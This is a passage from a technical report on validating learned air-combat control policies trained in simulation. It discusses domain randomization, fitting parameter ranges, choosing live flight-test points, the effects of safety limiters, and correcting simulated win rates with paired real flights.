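With continuous parameters, M is infinite, so Chen and colleagues divide C by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality and add a term for the remaining difference. If there are ten parameters, and "close" means that each lies within a particular tenth of its range, that probability is 10^−10. C is then multiplied by 10^10, and the bound is useless. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) also object that uniform sampling in many dimensions has an exponentially small chance of producing an accurate model.

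Chen and colleagues' policies have a memory of earlier steps, so they can identify which simulator they are in from the effects of their actions. This keeps the shortfall roughly proportional to the square root of the run's length. But the proof assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the run's length. A dogfight violates the assumption, because a destroyed aircraft does not return to the fight. A policy that pulls hard to test whether the wing will stall may lose the fight as a result.

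Hu and colleagues study linear systems with noisy, incomplete observations, and analyze training that minimizes the worst shortfall in the family instead of the average one. They again get a square-root bound, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in general. Their theorem assumes that the real system is in the family and that it settles without control. The F-16's airframe does not settle on its own, although the airframe and its flight control computer together might.

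These results also don't predict a policy's win rate, which a test team needs to know. They bound how much better another policy could do, but a policy that is nearly as good as the best possible one can still win only 40 percent of its fights against a strong opponent.

### Effects that no parameter can express

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains how the first premise can fail however wide the ranges are. Changing a parameter of a simulated robot has the same effect as adding joint torques that depend on the robot's state. The simulator's equations determine which patterns of added torque are possible, so randomization can reproduce the real system only if the discrepancy between the simulator and the real robot follows one of these patterns. Cha and colleagues name several friction and gearing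 effects that simplified motor models cannot reproduce.

The learned interceptor's straight-line lift formula has a similar limitation. Suppose that at an angle of attack of 60 degrees the real wing has stalled and its lift coefficient is 1, while the formula gives 3.3. To match the real wing there, the engineers would have to reduce the slope of the line by about 80 percent, but the formula would then give about 0.6 at 25 degrees instead of 1.6. No slope fits both points, so every simulator added by widening the range of slopes would still be wrong at one or both angles.

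Control delay can cause the same problem. If the simulator carries out every command immediately, no value of mass or drag will reproduce a response to a command from 80 milliseconds ago. Engineers can add delay as another parameter, but first they have to realize that it matters.

A wide randomization range can conceal an effect that the simulator lacks. Suppose the real drag equals its nominal value in gentle turns and 1.5 times that value in hard turns, while training varies a single drag multiplier from 0.7 to 1.6. Every measured multiplier falls inside the range, but no simulator in the family matches the real drag in both kinds of turn, because each uses the same multiplier for all turns. A policy with memory could make the problem worse. In training, the speed lost in gentle turns reliably predicted the speed lost in hard ones, so the policy may enter a hard turn expecting too little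 drag. A team can check for this by fitting the multiplier separately to recorded segments from different parts of the flight envelope. If the fitted values differ by more than measurement error can explain, the first premise is false.

Cha and colleagues randomize the form of the error as well as its size. A small neural network adds torques that depend on the robot's state, and the program redraws the network's weights for every run. The policy trains against many kinds of error that nobody had to specify in advance. On a humanoid robot 1.8 meters tall, this gave better transfer than existing methods. The engineers still have to choose a range, because they set the largest torque the network can add. They simulate delay separately by taking each command from a buffer of past commands. The random torques might sometimes resemble a stall, but a team would need data from real stalls to know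 how closely.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Even when the simulator's parameters can represent the real system, the ranges chosen for randomization may not include it. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees they will, and that performance can depend heavily on which parameters engineers randomize and how widely.

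*SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which domain randomization produces an unsafe policy even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. The policy must maximize reward while keeping some harm, such as damage, below a limit. The more rewarding action causes more harm in reality than the simulators predict. Training on any distribution over the simulators therefore produces a policy that takes this action and breaks the limit in the real system.

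Wide randomization ranges have a different drawback. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a pendulum of unknown mass and length, using a second simulator in place of the real pendulum. They compared randomization with measuring the pendulum's response to random torques. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

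| Training | Average reward on the target pendulum |
|---|---|
| Assumed values, no measurements | −771 |
| Wide ranges that include the true values, no measurements | −749 |
| Values estimated from 10 measured runs, no randomization | −344 |
| Values estimated from 50 measured runs, no randomization | −337 |

Including the true values in the ranges made almost no difference. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. Once the parameters had been measured, varying them by 50 percent around their estimates lowered the reward by 165 to 198. Yet the estimates did not have to be very accurate. After 50 runs, their average distance from the true values had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64. Some errors in a simulator have little effect on reward, as the simulation lemma implies.

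This was an easy case for measurement because only two values were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the target exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator's structure is wrong. They also note that policies trained with wide ranges may have needed more than 75,000 training steps. The algorithm they used normally produces policies without memory, which cannot identify the pendulum as Chen and colleagues' policies can.

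Automatic domain randomization chooses the parameter ranges during training. As *Physical AI* describes it, the method starts from calibrated values and expands or contracts each range according to how well the policy performs at its edges. The final ranges therefore depend on what the policy can handle and need not include the real system's values.

Randomizing images also works better with a good simulator. *DISCOVERSE* (2025) compared the real-world success rates of robot policies trained in four simulators, on tasks such as closing a laptop. Varying the images raised the average from 55 to 86.5 percent for the best simulator, but only from 6 to 10.5 percent for the worst.

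### Fitting the ranges to real data

A team with recordings can let the data determine the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that describes the parameters by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It chooses the μ and Σ that maximize

sum over recorded steps of ln [average over ξ of P_ξ(s′ | s, a)]

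where P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the simulator with parameters ξ assigns to the recorded next state. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the number of independent recorded steps grows, μ approaches the true parameters and Σ shrinks to zero. With enough data, the method therefore stops randomizing and settles on one simulator. For a finite family of M simulators, their bound on the policy's shortfall is up to M times tighter than the bound for uniform randomization.

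The proof assumes that the real system is in the family and that only the true parameters reproduce its behavior. If no simulator in the family is right, the method can still converge on the one that fits the recordings best, and the narrow distribution will make the team look more certain than it should be. The recordings also have to come from states where the parameters matter, so a team that fits its ranges to recordings of pilots' past flights still has the coverage problem.

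With limited data, the distribution can shrink too early, while its mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues counteract this by adding a bonus for wider distributions. They tested it on a simulated robot with four unknown masses. The bonus reduced the error in the estimated masses from 6.19 to 1.44 kilograms with 20 recorded runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kilograms with 40, so more data did not steadily reduce the error when the bonus was used. The experiment did not compare the performance of policies trained with the estimated masses.

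Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, also prefer a distribution over simulator settings to a single best one, because real data are scarce and no setting reproduces every detail of reality. They infer up to 39 physical parameters, together with a learned correction for errors that adjusting the parameters cannot fix.

Fujinami and colleagues show why some spread can be worth keeping. If a quantity grows by 5 percent per step without control but an engineer estimates 1 percent, the controller that is optimal for the estimate removes only 4.24 percent, and the quantity keeps growing by about 0.8 percent per step. A controller designed to work throughout a suitable range that includes 5 percent would stop the growth. Averaging over the range also protects against this failure, because in this kind of linear problem a controller's average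 penalty is infinite if it fails to stabilize even a small share of the sampled systems.

Fujinami and colleagues prove that if the randomization range is a confidence region computed from N experiments, the extra control cost falls in proportion to 1/N, the best possible rate. In their tests, which included a pendulum, randomization also did better than a single estimate when data were scarce. Rizvi and Tomar found the opposite, perhaps because they used fixed percentages instead of ranges based on the uncertainty in the data. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the model has the wrong structure. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the sampled linear systems stable throughout training, but leaves nonlinear systems to future work.

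### A good average with a bad case inside it

In a dogfight, the penalty for losing is finite, so a policy can lose in some simulators and still have the best average. Suppose training draws a drag multiplier uniformly between 0.7 and 1.3. An aggressive policy wins 95 percent of its fights when the multiplier is below 1.2 and 10 percent when it is above. A cautious policy wins 75 percent at every value. The aggressive policy's average is 81 percent (5/6 × 95 + 1/6 × 10), so training selects it. If the real multiplier is 1.25, the selected policy will win 10 percent of its fights, while the cautious one would have won 75 percent.

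Even for linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that a controller designed with domain randomization over a wide parameter distribution might have a very high cost near the true parameters while performing well elsewhere.

Plotting the win rate against the drag multiplier would expose the problem without any flights. With many parameters, the team would have to search the combinations for failures instead. If a policy succeeds in all of 300 randomly drawn simulators, the team can be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 percent of the family of simulators. But the real system is not a random draw from that family, and it could be in that 1 percent. Yu and Liu met a related problem in training. In their earlier work, they generated millions of terrains but drew the physical parameters only a few times for each, so training covered the combinations of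 terrain and parameters sparsely.

The second premise also assumes that the simulators are accurate in every state the policy enters during training, and randomization can increase the number of states it enters. The pursuit policy can hold hard turns for longer when drag is low, and it drops into low, slow flight when drag is high. According to *AirGym* (2025), a training platform for aerial robots, this variety is partly intended, because randomization encourages the policy to explore. But if every simulator models low, slow flight incorrectly in the same way, the policy learns from that error in runs that a single well-chosen simulator would never have produced.

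Domain randomization can also reduce the range of states a policy visits. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) reports that overly broad ranges can make policies conservative. A conservative pursuit policy might avoid hard turns and so visit fewer states. The team has to measure whether randomization widened or narrowed the set of visited states. To predict real performance, it needs the states the policy visits when the simulator's parameters are near the true ones, rather than the states pooled across the whole family of simulators.

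### Treating reality as one more training environment

Leibovich and colleagues turned the first premise into a test. If the real world is like another training environment, real observations should look familiar to the policy's neural network. Their score, called Validate on Sim, Detect on Real, combines two measurements:

- **Performance in simulation.** The policy attempts the task in simulators that it did not train on.
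- **Familiarity of real data.** The team records how the units in one layer of the network respond during training and fits a probability distribution to those responses. It then feeds real images to the network and calculates how likely the new responses are under that distribution.

The method rescales each of the two measurements so that the worst policy in the group scores 0 and the best scores 1, then multiplies the two scores. A policy has to do well on both to rank highly.

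In the experiments, a robot arm guided by a fixed camera had to grasp and lift a 4-centimeter cube. Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies with 20 different randomization settings, varying textures, lighting and camera position. To find the true ranking, they gave every policy 49 attempts on the real robot and then repeated the whole evaluation, which took about 130 robot hours. Success rates ranged from 0 to 92 percent. The two evaluations ranked the policies almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 for success.

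The team calculated 225 rankings, using different network layers, probability models, simulator settings and measures of success. The combined score matched the real ranking better than simulated performance alone in 87 percent of cases, and better than familiarity alone in 86 percent. It used only 100 real images from a scripted controller, and 64 images of starting positions worked about as well. It also outperformed two existing methods in every case, although those methods used 2,940 real attempts by the policies being tested. The 225 cases are not independent, because they share one robot, one task and the same 60 policies.

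The familiarity check helped most when the simulated test was easy. When the test had no randomization, the combined score improved the correlation with the real ranking by an average of 53 percent over simulated performance alone, compared with 5 percent under heavy randomization. The improvement was smaller there because a demanding test across many simulators already provided most of the information the real images could add.

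The score ranks policies within a group but does not predict how often any of them will succeed. If all 60 policies were bad, one would still rank first. The score also tests only whether images look familiar, and Leibovich and colleagues leave mass and friction to future work. Extending it to flight would require sequences of states and actions from maneuvers like the policy's own, because an error in simulated drag appears only in what happens after the policy acts. A single state, such as 250 knots at an angle of attack of 25 degrees, looks the same to the policy whether the drag is right or wrong.

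### What is left to validate

How much validation a team can skip depends on the parameter. Suppose the pursuit policy's simulated win rate stays between 79 and 81 percent as the aircraft's weight varies by 10 percent, and the team can measure that weight to within 2 percent by weighing the aircraft. The team then has little reason to fly tests to refine its weight estimate, provided the result also holds when other parameters vary.

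| Question about the simulator | What randomization does to it |
|---|---|
| What is the exact value of a parameter that hardly affects the result, such as weight in this example? | Removes it, if measurements place the real value well inside the range |
| What is the value of a parameter that affects the result, such as drag in hard turns? | Turns it into two questions: do flight data support the range, and does one value fit all the states the policy visits? |
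| Does the simulator include stalls, wakes, delays and false detections? | Leaves it unchanged for any effect missing from the whole family |
| How often will the policy win in reality? | Replaces one prediction with a range, which is reliable only if the family includes reality |

*Physical AI* recommends reporting the gaps in observation, dynamics and actuation separately, along with robustness to changes outside the calibrated range. Separate reporting would keep a team from presenting success with varied images as evidence about drag.

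The last row of the table matters most for a decision. If the policy wins between 55 and 90 percent of its fights across the family and the team requires 70 percent, the team cannot tell from the simulations whether the policy is good enough. An average of 78 percent does not settle the question, because the average depends on how often the program drew each drag value, and engineers may have chosen those frequencies for training without evidence about the real aircraft.

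## Choosing live test points from the visited states

Domain randomization leaves a team with questions that only the real aircraft can answer, such as whether the simulator is right about drag in hard turns. The team may have only a few dozen flights to answer them. Each flight begins at a live test point, a planned condition or maneuver for the real system. For a learned policy, engineers can take these points from the states it visits, in six steps:

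1. Freeze the policy. Retraining would change the visited states, and the plan would then test the simulator in the wrong places.
2. Run the policy many times in the simulator, against varied opponents and with varied parameters such as drag and control delay, as when measuring coverage.
3. Group the visited states and actions into maneuvers, such as hard turns at a high angle of attack. The simulator's error should be similar throughout a group, but there should be few enough groups that the team can fly most of them.
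4. Rank the groups by how much time the policy spends in them, how serious an error there would be and how little evidence exists.
5. For each group near the top, search the simulator for starting conditions from which the policy reliably reaches it.
6. Fly from those starting conditions, compare the simulated and real motion, and update the ranking.

Sampling theory offers one way to combine the three criteria in step 4. Suppose a group makes up a share W of the visited states, the simulator's error there varies between flights with standard deviation σ, and the team already has n independent flights in the group. The group then adds W²σ² ÷ n to the variance of the estimated average error, and one more flight reduces this by W²σ² ÷ (n × (n + 1)). With a weight h for the consequences of an error, this gives

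priority = (W × h × σ)² ÷ (n × (n + 1))

The priority is infinite when n is zero, so every group gets at least one flight. In the pursuit, the ranking might look like this:

| Group | Share of steps (W) | Consequence (h) | Spread of error in knots (σ) | Flights so far (n) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle turns | 55% | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.0002 |
| Hard turns at high angles of attack | 38% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.77 |
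| Low, slow flight | 5% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Close head-on passes | 2% | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |

The next four flights should go to hard turns. Those flights lower the priority of hard turns to 0.165, so the fifth flight should go to low, slow flight. The policy spends more than half its time in gentle turns, but they need no more flights. Because the consequence weights are judgments, the team should set them before it knows which ones favor the simulator.

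### When the aircraft never arrives

A test point fixes only the starting state of a run. Pilots can set up two aircraft a mile apart at 20,000 feet and 350 knots, but they can't start a run with one of them at a 38-degree angle of attack, rolling left, with the opponent crossing its nose. The policy has to fly to that state from the starting setup, and the real physics determine whether it gets there.

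Suppose 90 percent of simulated flights from a given starting point reach the hard turn the team wants to test, but none of five real flights from there does. If the simulator were right, the chance of this would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The team has no measurements from the hard turn, but it has learned that the simulator is wrong about something on the way there. It can look for the error by comparing short segments of the recorded flights with the simulator.

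This reasoning works best for starts with a high simulated arrival rate. If only half of the simulated runs reached the turn, five failures in a row would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. The team should also rule out other explanations, such as an opponent that flew differently or a safety pilot who took over.

To get data from the turn itself, a human pilot or a scripted controller could fly the aircraft into a similar state and then hand control to the policy. But the aircraft might reach that state more slowly, with different airflow over the wing and different values stored in its flight control computer. Such a flight tests the simulator near the state of interest, but it can't measure how often the policy would get there by itself.

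### Three ways to spend 40 test points

A space-filling design spreads the test points as evenly as possible over the flight envelope. It doesn't depend on a policy, so its results remain useful after retraining. But 40 points cover very little of a thirty-dimensional space, and many of those points may lie in states the policy never enters. Sampling states in proportion to how often the policy visits them avoids testing unvisited states, but it still puts many points where the simulator's error hardly varies and a few flights would be enough.

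A third design multiplies each group's share of visits by the expected spread of its error and divides the points in that proportion. In the earlier two-region example, the policy spends 60 percent of its steps in region A (moderate angles of attack), where the simulator is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and 40 percent in region B (high angles), where it is wrong 5 percent of the time. If p is the chance of a wrong step, a right-or-wrong measurement has a standard deviation of √(p × (1 − p)):

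- A: 0.60 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.019
- B: 0.40 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.087

B therefore gets 0.087 ÷ (0.087 + 0.019), or 82 percent, of the points, so a set of 40 has about 33 in B and 7 in A. The table compares the designs, assuming that A and B each fill half of the envelope and each point yields one independent measurement.

| Design | Points in A | Points in B | Standard error of the policy's estimated error rate |
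|---|---|---|---|
| Space-filling | 20 | 20 | 2.0 percentage points |
| In proportion to visits | 24 | 16 | 2.2 percentage points |
| Visits times spread | 7 | 33 | 1.7 percentage points |

The true rate is 2.1 percent, so none of the designs measures it well with 40 right-or-wrong results. A team would learn more from each flight by measuring the size of the error in knots or degrees. The example also shows that sampling by visits alone can do worse than an even spread, because the less visited region may need more measurements.

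The third design uses the spread in each region, which the team has to guess before testing. A moderately wrong guess does little harm. If the team guesses an error rate of 1 percent in B instead of 5, it puts 27 test points there, and the standard error rises only to 1.8 percentage points. If it swaps its guesses for the two regions, it puts only 4 test points in B, and the standard error rises to 4.4 percentage points.

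A small first batch of flights can improve the guesses, but it can also mislead. Five measurements in B will all be correct 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). The observed spread is then zero, and a rule based on it would send no more flights to B. A team should instead use a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, which is still 45 percent after five correct results (at 95 percent confidence).

The number of live tests needed in a region depends on the spread of the simulator's error there, not its average. If the simulator always overstates speed by exactly 5 knots in some maneuver, the first flight or two will reveal it, and further flights add nothing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones and suggests concentrating future real tests where the gap between simulation and reality is larger. That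 is a sensible way to find errors, but a large, constant gap takes few flights to measure.

Because the sampling is uneven, the team also has to weight each region's error rate by the policy's share of steps there when calculating the average. With 33 of the 40 points in B, the unweighted average would be about 4.1 percent, nearly twice the true figure.

### Choosing the next point after each flight

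A team can choose each test point based on the results so far, instead of fixing all 40 in advance. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this approach on a robot arm with a fixed policy. They varied an object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height and the camera viewpoint, which gave hundreds of possible setups per task.

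The method starts with a few random setups and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score, and the uncertainty of that score, for every setup. It then runs the real robot in the setup expected to be most informative and refits the model. One selection rule picks the setup with the most uncertain score. Another picks the setup that would most reduce the total uncertainty over all setups, so it favors tests that also provide information about nearby setups.

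Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks so they could compare the model's predictions with measured scores. With a budget of 100 trials, choosing setups this way typically took 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing.

The method estimates how well a policy performs and gives every setup equal importance. A flight-test team could instead fit the model to the difference between simulated and real results, and weight the uncertainty in each group of states by how often the policy visits that group. The model would still depend on similar conditions giving similar results, which can fail where the wing begins to stall. The method may also reduce testing by less in flight, where a team can't set up every condition directly as Liao and colleagues could.

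A team that uses the simulator to predict which test will be most informative is relying on the model it is trying to check. Parikh and colleagues point out that experiment-design methods usually assume the model used to score possible tests also generates the data. If every version of the simulator leaves out the stall, all versions will make similar predictions for hard turns, and the predicted value of a test there will be low. Including a few points chosen at random or by engineers who know the aircraft protects against this.

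The team must also decide in advance what each flight is for. According to *Physical AI*, trials used to select a policy cannot certify it, just as data used to fit a simulator cannot validate it. If the team uses ten flights to correct the drag model, it needs new flights in the same region to check the correction.

### Training a policy to expose the simulator

The designs above look for errors where one policy happens to go. Dann and colleagues search for the policy whose performance the simulator predicts worst, and they treat this search as a learning problem of its own. A policy trains in the real system, but its reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error:

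error reward(s, a) = distance between f_sim(s, a) and f_real(s, a)

Where chance affects the next state, the distance is the smallest average change that would turn one range of outcomes into the other. Dann and colleagues prove that, for every policy under consideration,

|G(π)| ≤ γ × L × (largest total error reward any of these policies can collect)

Here G(π) is the gap between predicted and real performance, γ is the discount factor, and L is the maximum change in predicted value per unit of distance between states. If even a policy trained to find errors collects little error reward, the simulator predicts the performance of all these policies well.

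The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call this relation a duality. The policy that collects the most error may therefore not have the largest performance gap, because its errors could have no effect on the score or could cancel out.

The algorithm cycles through three tasks. A neural network called a critic learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones, which provides an estimate of the simulator's error. The simulator then learns to reduce that error, and a policy collects new data where the error remains large. In a simple demonstration, an agent crosses a room through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it downward. Random data rarely covered the gap. The critic's error estimate was high there, so the next rounds collected data in the gap, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

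The pendulum comparison described earlier was one of five tests of this algorithm, on simulated systems with 3 to 23 state variables. The initial data contained few examples from the regions where motion changes abruptly, such as at ground contacts and joint limits. In those regions, the new simulators' prediction error was lower than a standard simulator's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20.

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing data well. The standard simulator learned only from the initial data, while the algorithm kept collecting more, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data alone. The algorithm could also sample any state, which no flight-test team can do.

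In a second, fairer experiment, both methods collected a million steps, one by seeking errors and the other by seeking task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting simulators. Policies trained in the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the reward-seeking method's simulators failed on three. This is good evidence that a policy seeking reward can leave important parts of a simulator untested, although the "real" systems in both experiments were themselves simulations.

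At fifty steps per second, a million steps would take about five and a half hours of flight under a policy rewarded for finding simulator errors. A safety board is unlikely to allow that. A team could instead train the error-seeking policy in simulation, using the disagreement between several versions of the simulator in place of the real error. The team would then fly only the few maneuvers the search found, after reviewing each one. The search would still miss any effect absent from every version.

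Such a search can also lead to irrelevant places. Dann and colleagues give the example of a robot that has already fallen, whose chaotic motion is hard to predict but has no bearing on the task. They therefore reward the policy for task performance as well as for finding errors:

reward = α × task reward + estimated error

The larger α is, the closer the search stays to competent behavior. In the pursuit, a large α would favor errors that occur while the aircraft is still in the fight over errors in a hopeless spin. But if α is too large, the search may miss a spin that the real aircraft enters by accident.

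Focusing too heavily on the largest errors can be wasteful even in simulation. For a simulated hopping robot, Dann and colleagues limited the weight of selected samples relative to ordinary ones. Raising the limit from 3 to 10 increased the error in the sensitive regions from 0.077 to 0.119, not far below the standard simulator's 0.140, and made it vary more between repetitions. A flight-test plan should likewise keep some ordinary points.

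### Learning in simulation how to explore

If the real aircraft keeps failing to reach a maneuver, the policy under test may be the wrong one for collecting data there. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that exploring requires less precision than completing a task, so a simulator too inaccurate to produce a successful policy may still produce policies that gather useful data.

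One experiment used a robot arm that had to push a puck from the center of a table to its edge. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real robot, even with domain randomization. Continuing to train the simulated task policy on data it collected itself failed in all six attempts. A second approach also used data from 15 exploration policies, which had been rewarded in training for behaving differently from one another as well as for making progress on the task. It succeeded in all six attempts, largely because the exploration policies pushed the puck more often.

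Adding random actions to a failing policy may not be enough to find out how the simulator differs from reality. Suppose a system has two possible actions at each step, and the difference shows up only in a state reached by choosing the first action 19 times in a row. Random choices reach that state about once in 524,000 attempts. An exploration policy can learn the sequence in the simulator, provided the simulator is right up to that point.

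Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real runs their method needs grows only polynomially with the length of a run, while the simpler methods can need exponentially many. But the proof requires a very accurate simulator. With 30 features describing the state and action, 100 steps and 10 possible actions, the simulator's chance of getting a step wrong would have to be below about one in 190 million everywhere. The experiments give more reason than the theorem to expect the method to work with an ordinary simulator.

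Random actions are still useful. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that policies that cover the simulator's states well may not cover those of a slightly different real system. Their method therefore uses an exploration policy to bring the system close to the states of interest, then takes random actions from there. A crewed aircraft would need small, planned changes to the policy's commands instead of random actions.

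Later work has put more limits on exploration. Parikh and colleagues use the simulator to choose an experiment with a fixed duration and a capped predicted loss, whereas they describe the 2024 method as transferring a strategy for continued exploration. Dann and colleagues direct exploration at the simulator's errors but do not cap the danger. A flight-test team would need both, since it has to find the simulator's errors and say beforehand what limits the aircraft must stay within.

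### How safety limits change the data

A safety system on the X-62A monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human pilot, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that every AI flight test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. This protection made the tests possible, but it also ends runs just before the aircraft reaches the states where the simulator may be least reliable.

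Runs ended by a safety trip are not a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the estimate of the simulator's error. Suppose a trip ends 8 of 20 runs because the real aircraft lost speed faster than the simulated one. The simulator's speed error would have been 10 knots in those runs had they finished, and was 2 knots in the other 12. Averaging only the completed runs gives an error of 2 knots, while the average over all 20 would have been 5.2 knots. A team should therefore count each trip as a result, compare the real and simulated motion up to that moment, and check whether the simulated aircraft trips as often.

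A limiter that acts gradually also changes the actions. The one in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which the X-62A flew with a human pilot, mixes the pilot's command with a backup maneuver:

executed command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. If the pilot requests 5 g, the backup maneuver requires 1 g and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives a 4 g command. A team that feeds the requested 5 g into its simulator would wrongly blame the simulator for the difference between the simulated and measured responses. The team must also record the executed command and include the limiter in closed-loop simulations.

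The limiter also affects motion well inside the limits. During the tests, it became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Motion recorded in these conditions reflects both the pilot and the limiter. Flights near a limit can still expose model errors. The tests capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the cap by fractions of a g because the limiter's model of the actuators was too simple.

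An altitude floor also excludes every state below it from the data. One of these tests set the floor at 18,700 feet, where the air is little more than half as dense as at sea level, while Pope and colleagues' simulated duels allowed flight down to 1,000 feet. A live pursuit above the higher floor could not check the simulated forces on an aircraft fighting in the dense air near the ground.

How much this matters depends on whether the limits stay in place after testing. If the policy will always fly with the same limiter, it will not visit states beyond those limits, so the team does not need to validate the simulator there. If the limits apply only during tests, the unrestricted policy will visit states that the tests did not cover. The team could then move the limits outward in small steps, checking the simulator's prediction for each step before taking the next. Wind tunnels and small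 uncrewed aircraft can supply some data from beyond the last safe step, although the airflow over a small model may differ from that over a full-size wing.

### Leaving room for other actions

Points drawn from one frozen policy cover only the actions that policy takes, so they cannot reveal a change that affects only other actions. A team that expects to retrain should therefore fly some points with small planned changes to the policy's commands.

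A team can also train several policies from different random starting values and compare the states they visit. A maneuver that most of the policies use is likely to survive retraining, so a test of it will probably remain useful. If only one policy uses a maneuver, the test result may be obsolete after the next round of training.

These extra points leave fewer for the policy under test. In the two-region example, setting aside 8 of the 40 points would raise the standard error from 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. A team about to retrain can accept that small increase, but a team whose policy is final doesn't need the extra points.

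## Estimating real performance from paired simulated and real runs

A team that only needs to know how often its policy wins doesn't need to find the states where the simulator is wrong. It can fly the policy from a few randomly drawn starts, simulate it from the same starts, and use the differences in results to correct the average of thousands of further simulated runs. This method compares only the results of runs, so it doesn't require density ratios or a comparison of state trajectories.

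### The estimator

Let R be the result of a real run, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let S be the result of the simulated run from the same start. The team has n such pairs, plus m simulated runs from other starts. The simplest corrected estimate is

estimate = average of S over the m extra runs + average of (R − S) over the n pairs

Statisticians call the second term the rectifier. If the simulator overstates the win rate by 10 points, then on average the first term is 10 points too high and the rectifier subtracts 10. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it less precise.

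The team can also give the simulator a weight b:

estimate = average of R over the pairs + b × (average of S over the extra runs − average of S over the pairs)

With b = 1, this is the first formula rearranged. The team may have happened to draw easy starts for its flights. If the policy also wins more often in simulation from those starts than from starts in general, the formula lowers the estimate of the real win rate to compensate. S, used this way, is called a control variate.

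Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight. Let σ_R and σ_S be the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and let ρ be the correlation between them across starts. Then

variance of the estimate = (σ_R² − 2bρσ_Rσ_S + b²σ_S²) ÷ n + b²σ_S² ÷ m

The first part comes from the pairs and the second from the extra runs. The sum is smallest when b = ρ × (σ_R ÷ σ_S) × m ÷ (m + n), which gives

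variance of the estimate = (σ_R² ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × m ÷ (m + n))

An estimate from n real flights alone would have a variance of σ_R² ÷ n. With a very large number of simulated runs, pairing reduces this variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired simulated and real results. The team can then reach the same precision with 9 percent fewer flights at a correlation of 0.3, 25 percent fewer at 0.5 and 81 percent fewer at 0.9.

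### Forty flights

Suppose the pursuit policy flies 40 fights from randomly drawn starts, and the simulator repeats each one:

| | Simulated win | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real win | 24 | 2 |
| Real loss | 6 | 8 |

The policy wins 65 percent of the real fights and 75 percent of the simulated ones. In 4,000 more simulated fights it wins 71 percent, so the 40 starts were slightly easier than average, at least in simulation. The correlation is 0.54 and the best weight is about 0.6, so the estimate is

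65 + 0.6 × (71 − 75) = 62.6 percent

The combined estimate has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the flights alone. Without simulation, the team would need about 57 flights to be this precise. With a weight of 1, the 40 pairs would be only as precise as about 47 flights.

The saving is modest even though the simulator correctly predicted the outcome of 32 of the 40 fights. A simulator whose results were unrelated to the real ones would still match about 23 of them, because the policy usually wins in both.

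Forty pairs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.28 to 0.73, so the eventual saving could be between 8 and 54 percent. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs. Expecting a high correlation is therefore not a good reason to cancel flights in advance.

### Results from cars and robots

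Luo, Yang and colleagues tested the method on a driving policy and a four-legged robot. The driving simulator reconstructs recorded drives, and the robot follows speed commands for two seconds at a time. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents SureSim, which applies the rectifier to a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. SureSim gives partial credit for incomplete attempts.

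| Test | Pairs | Extra simulated results | Correlation | Gain over real runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Yang and colleagues, cars at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
| Same, cars on curvy roads | 75 | 423 | Above 0.9 | Variance 70% lower |
| Same, four-legged robot, speed error | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| SureSim, policy trained on one object | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
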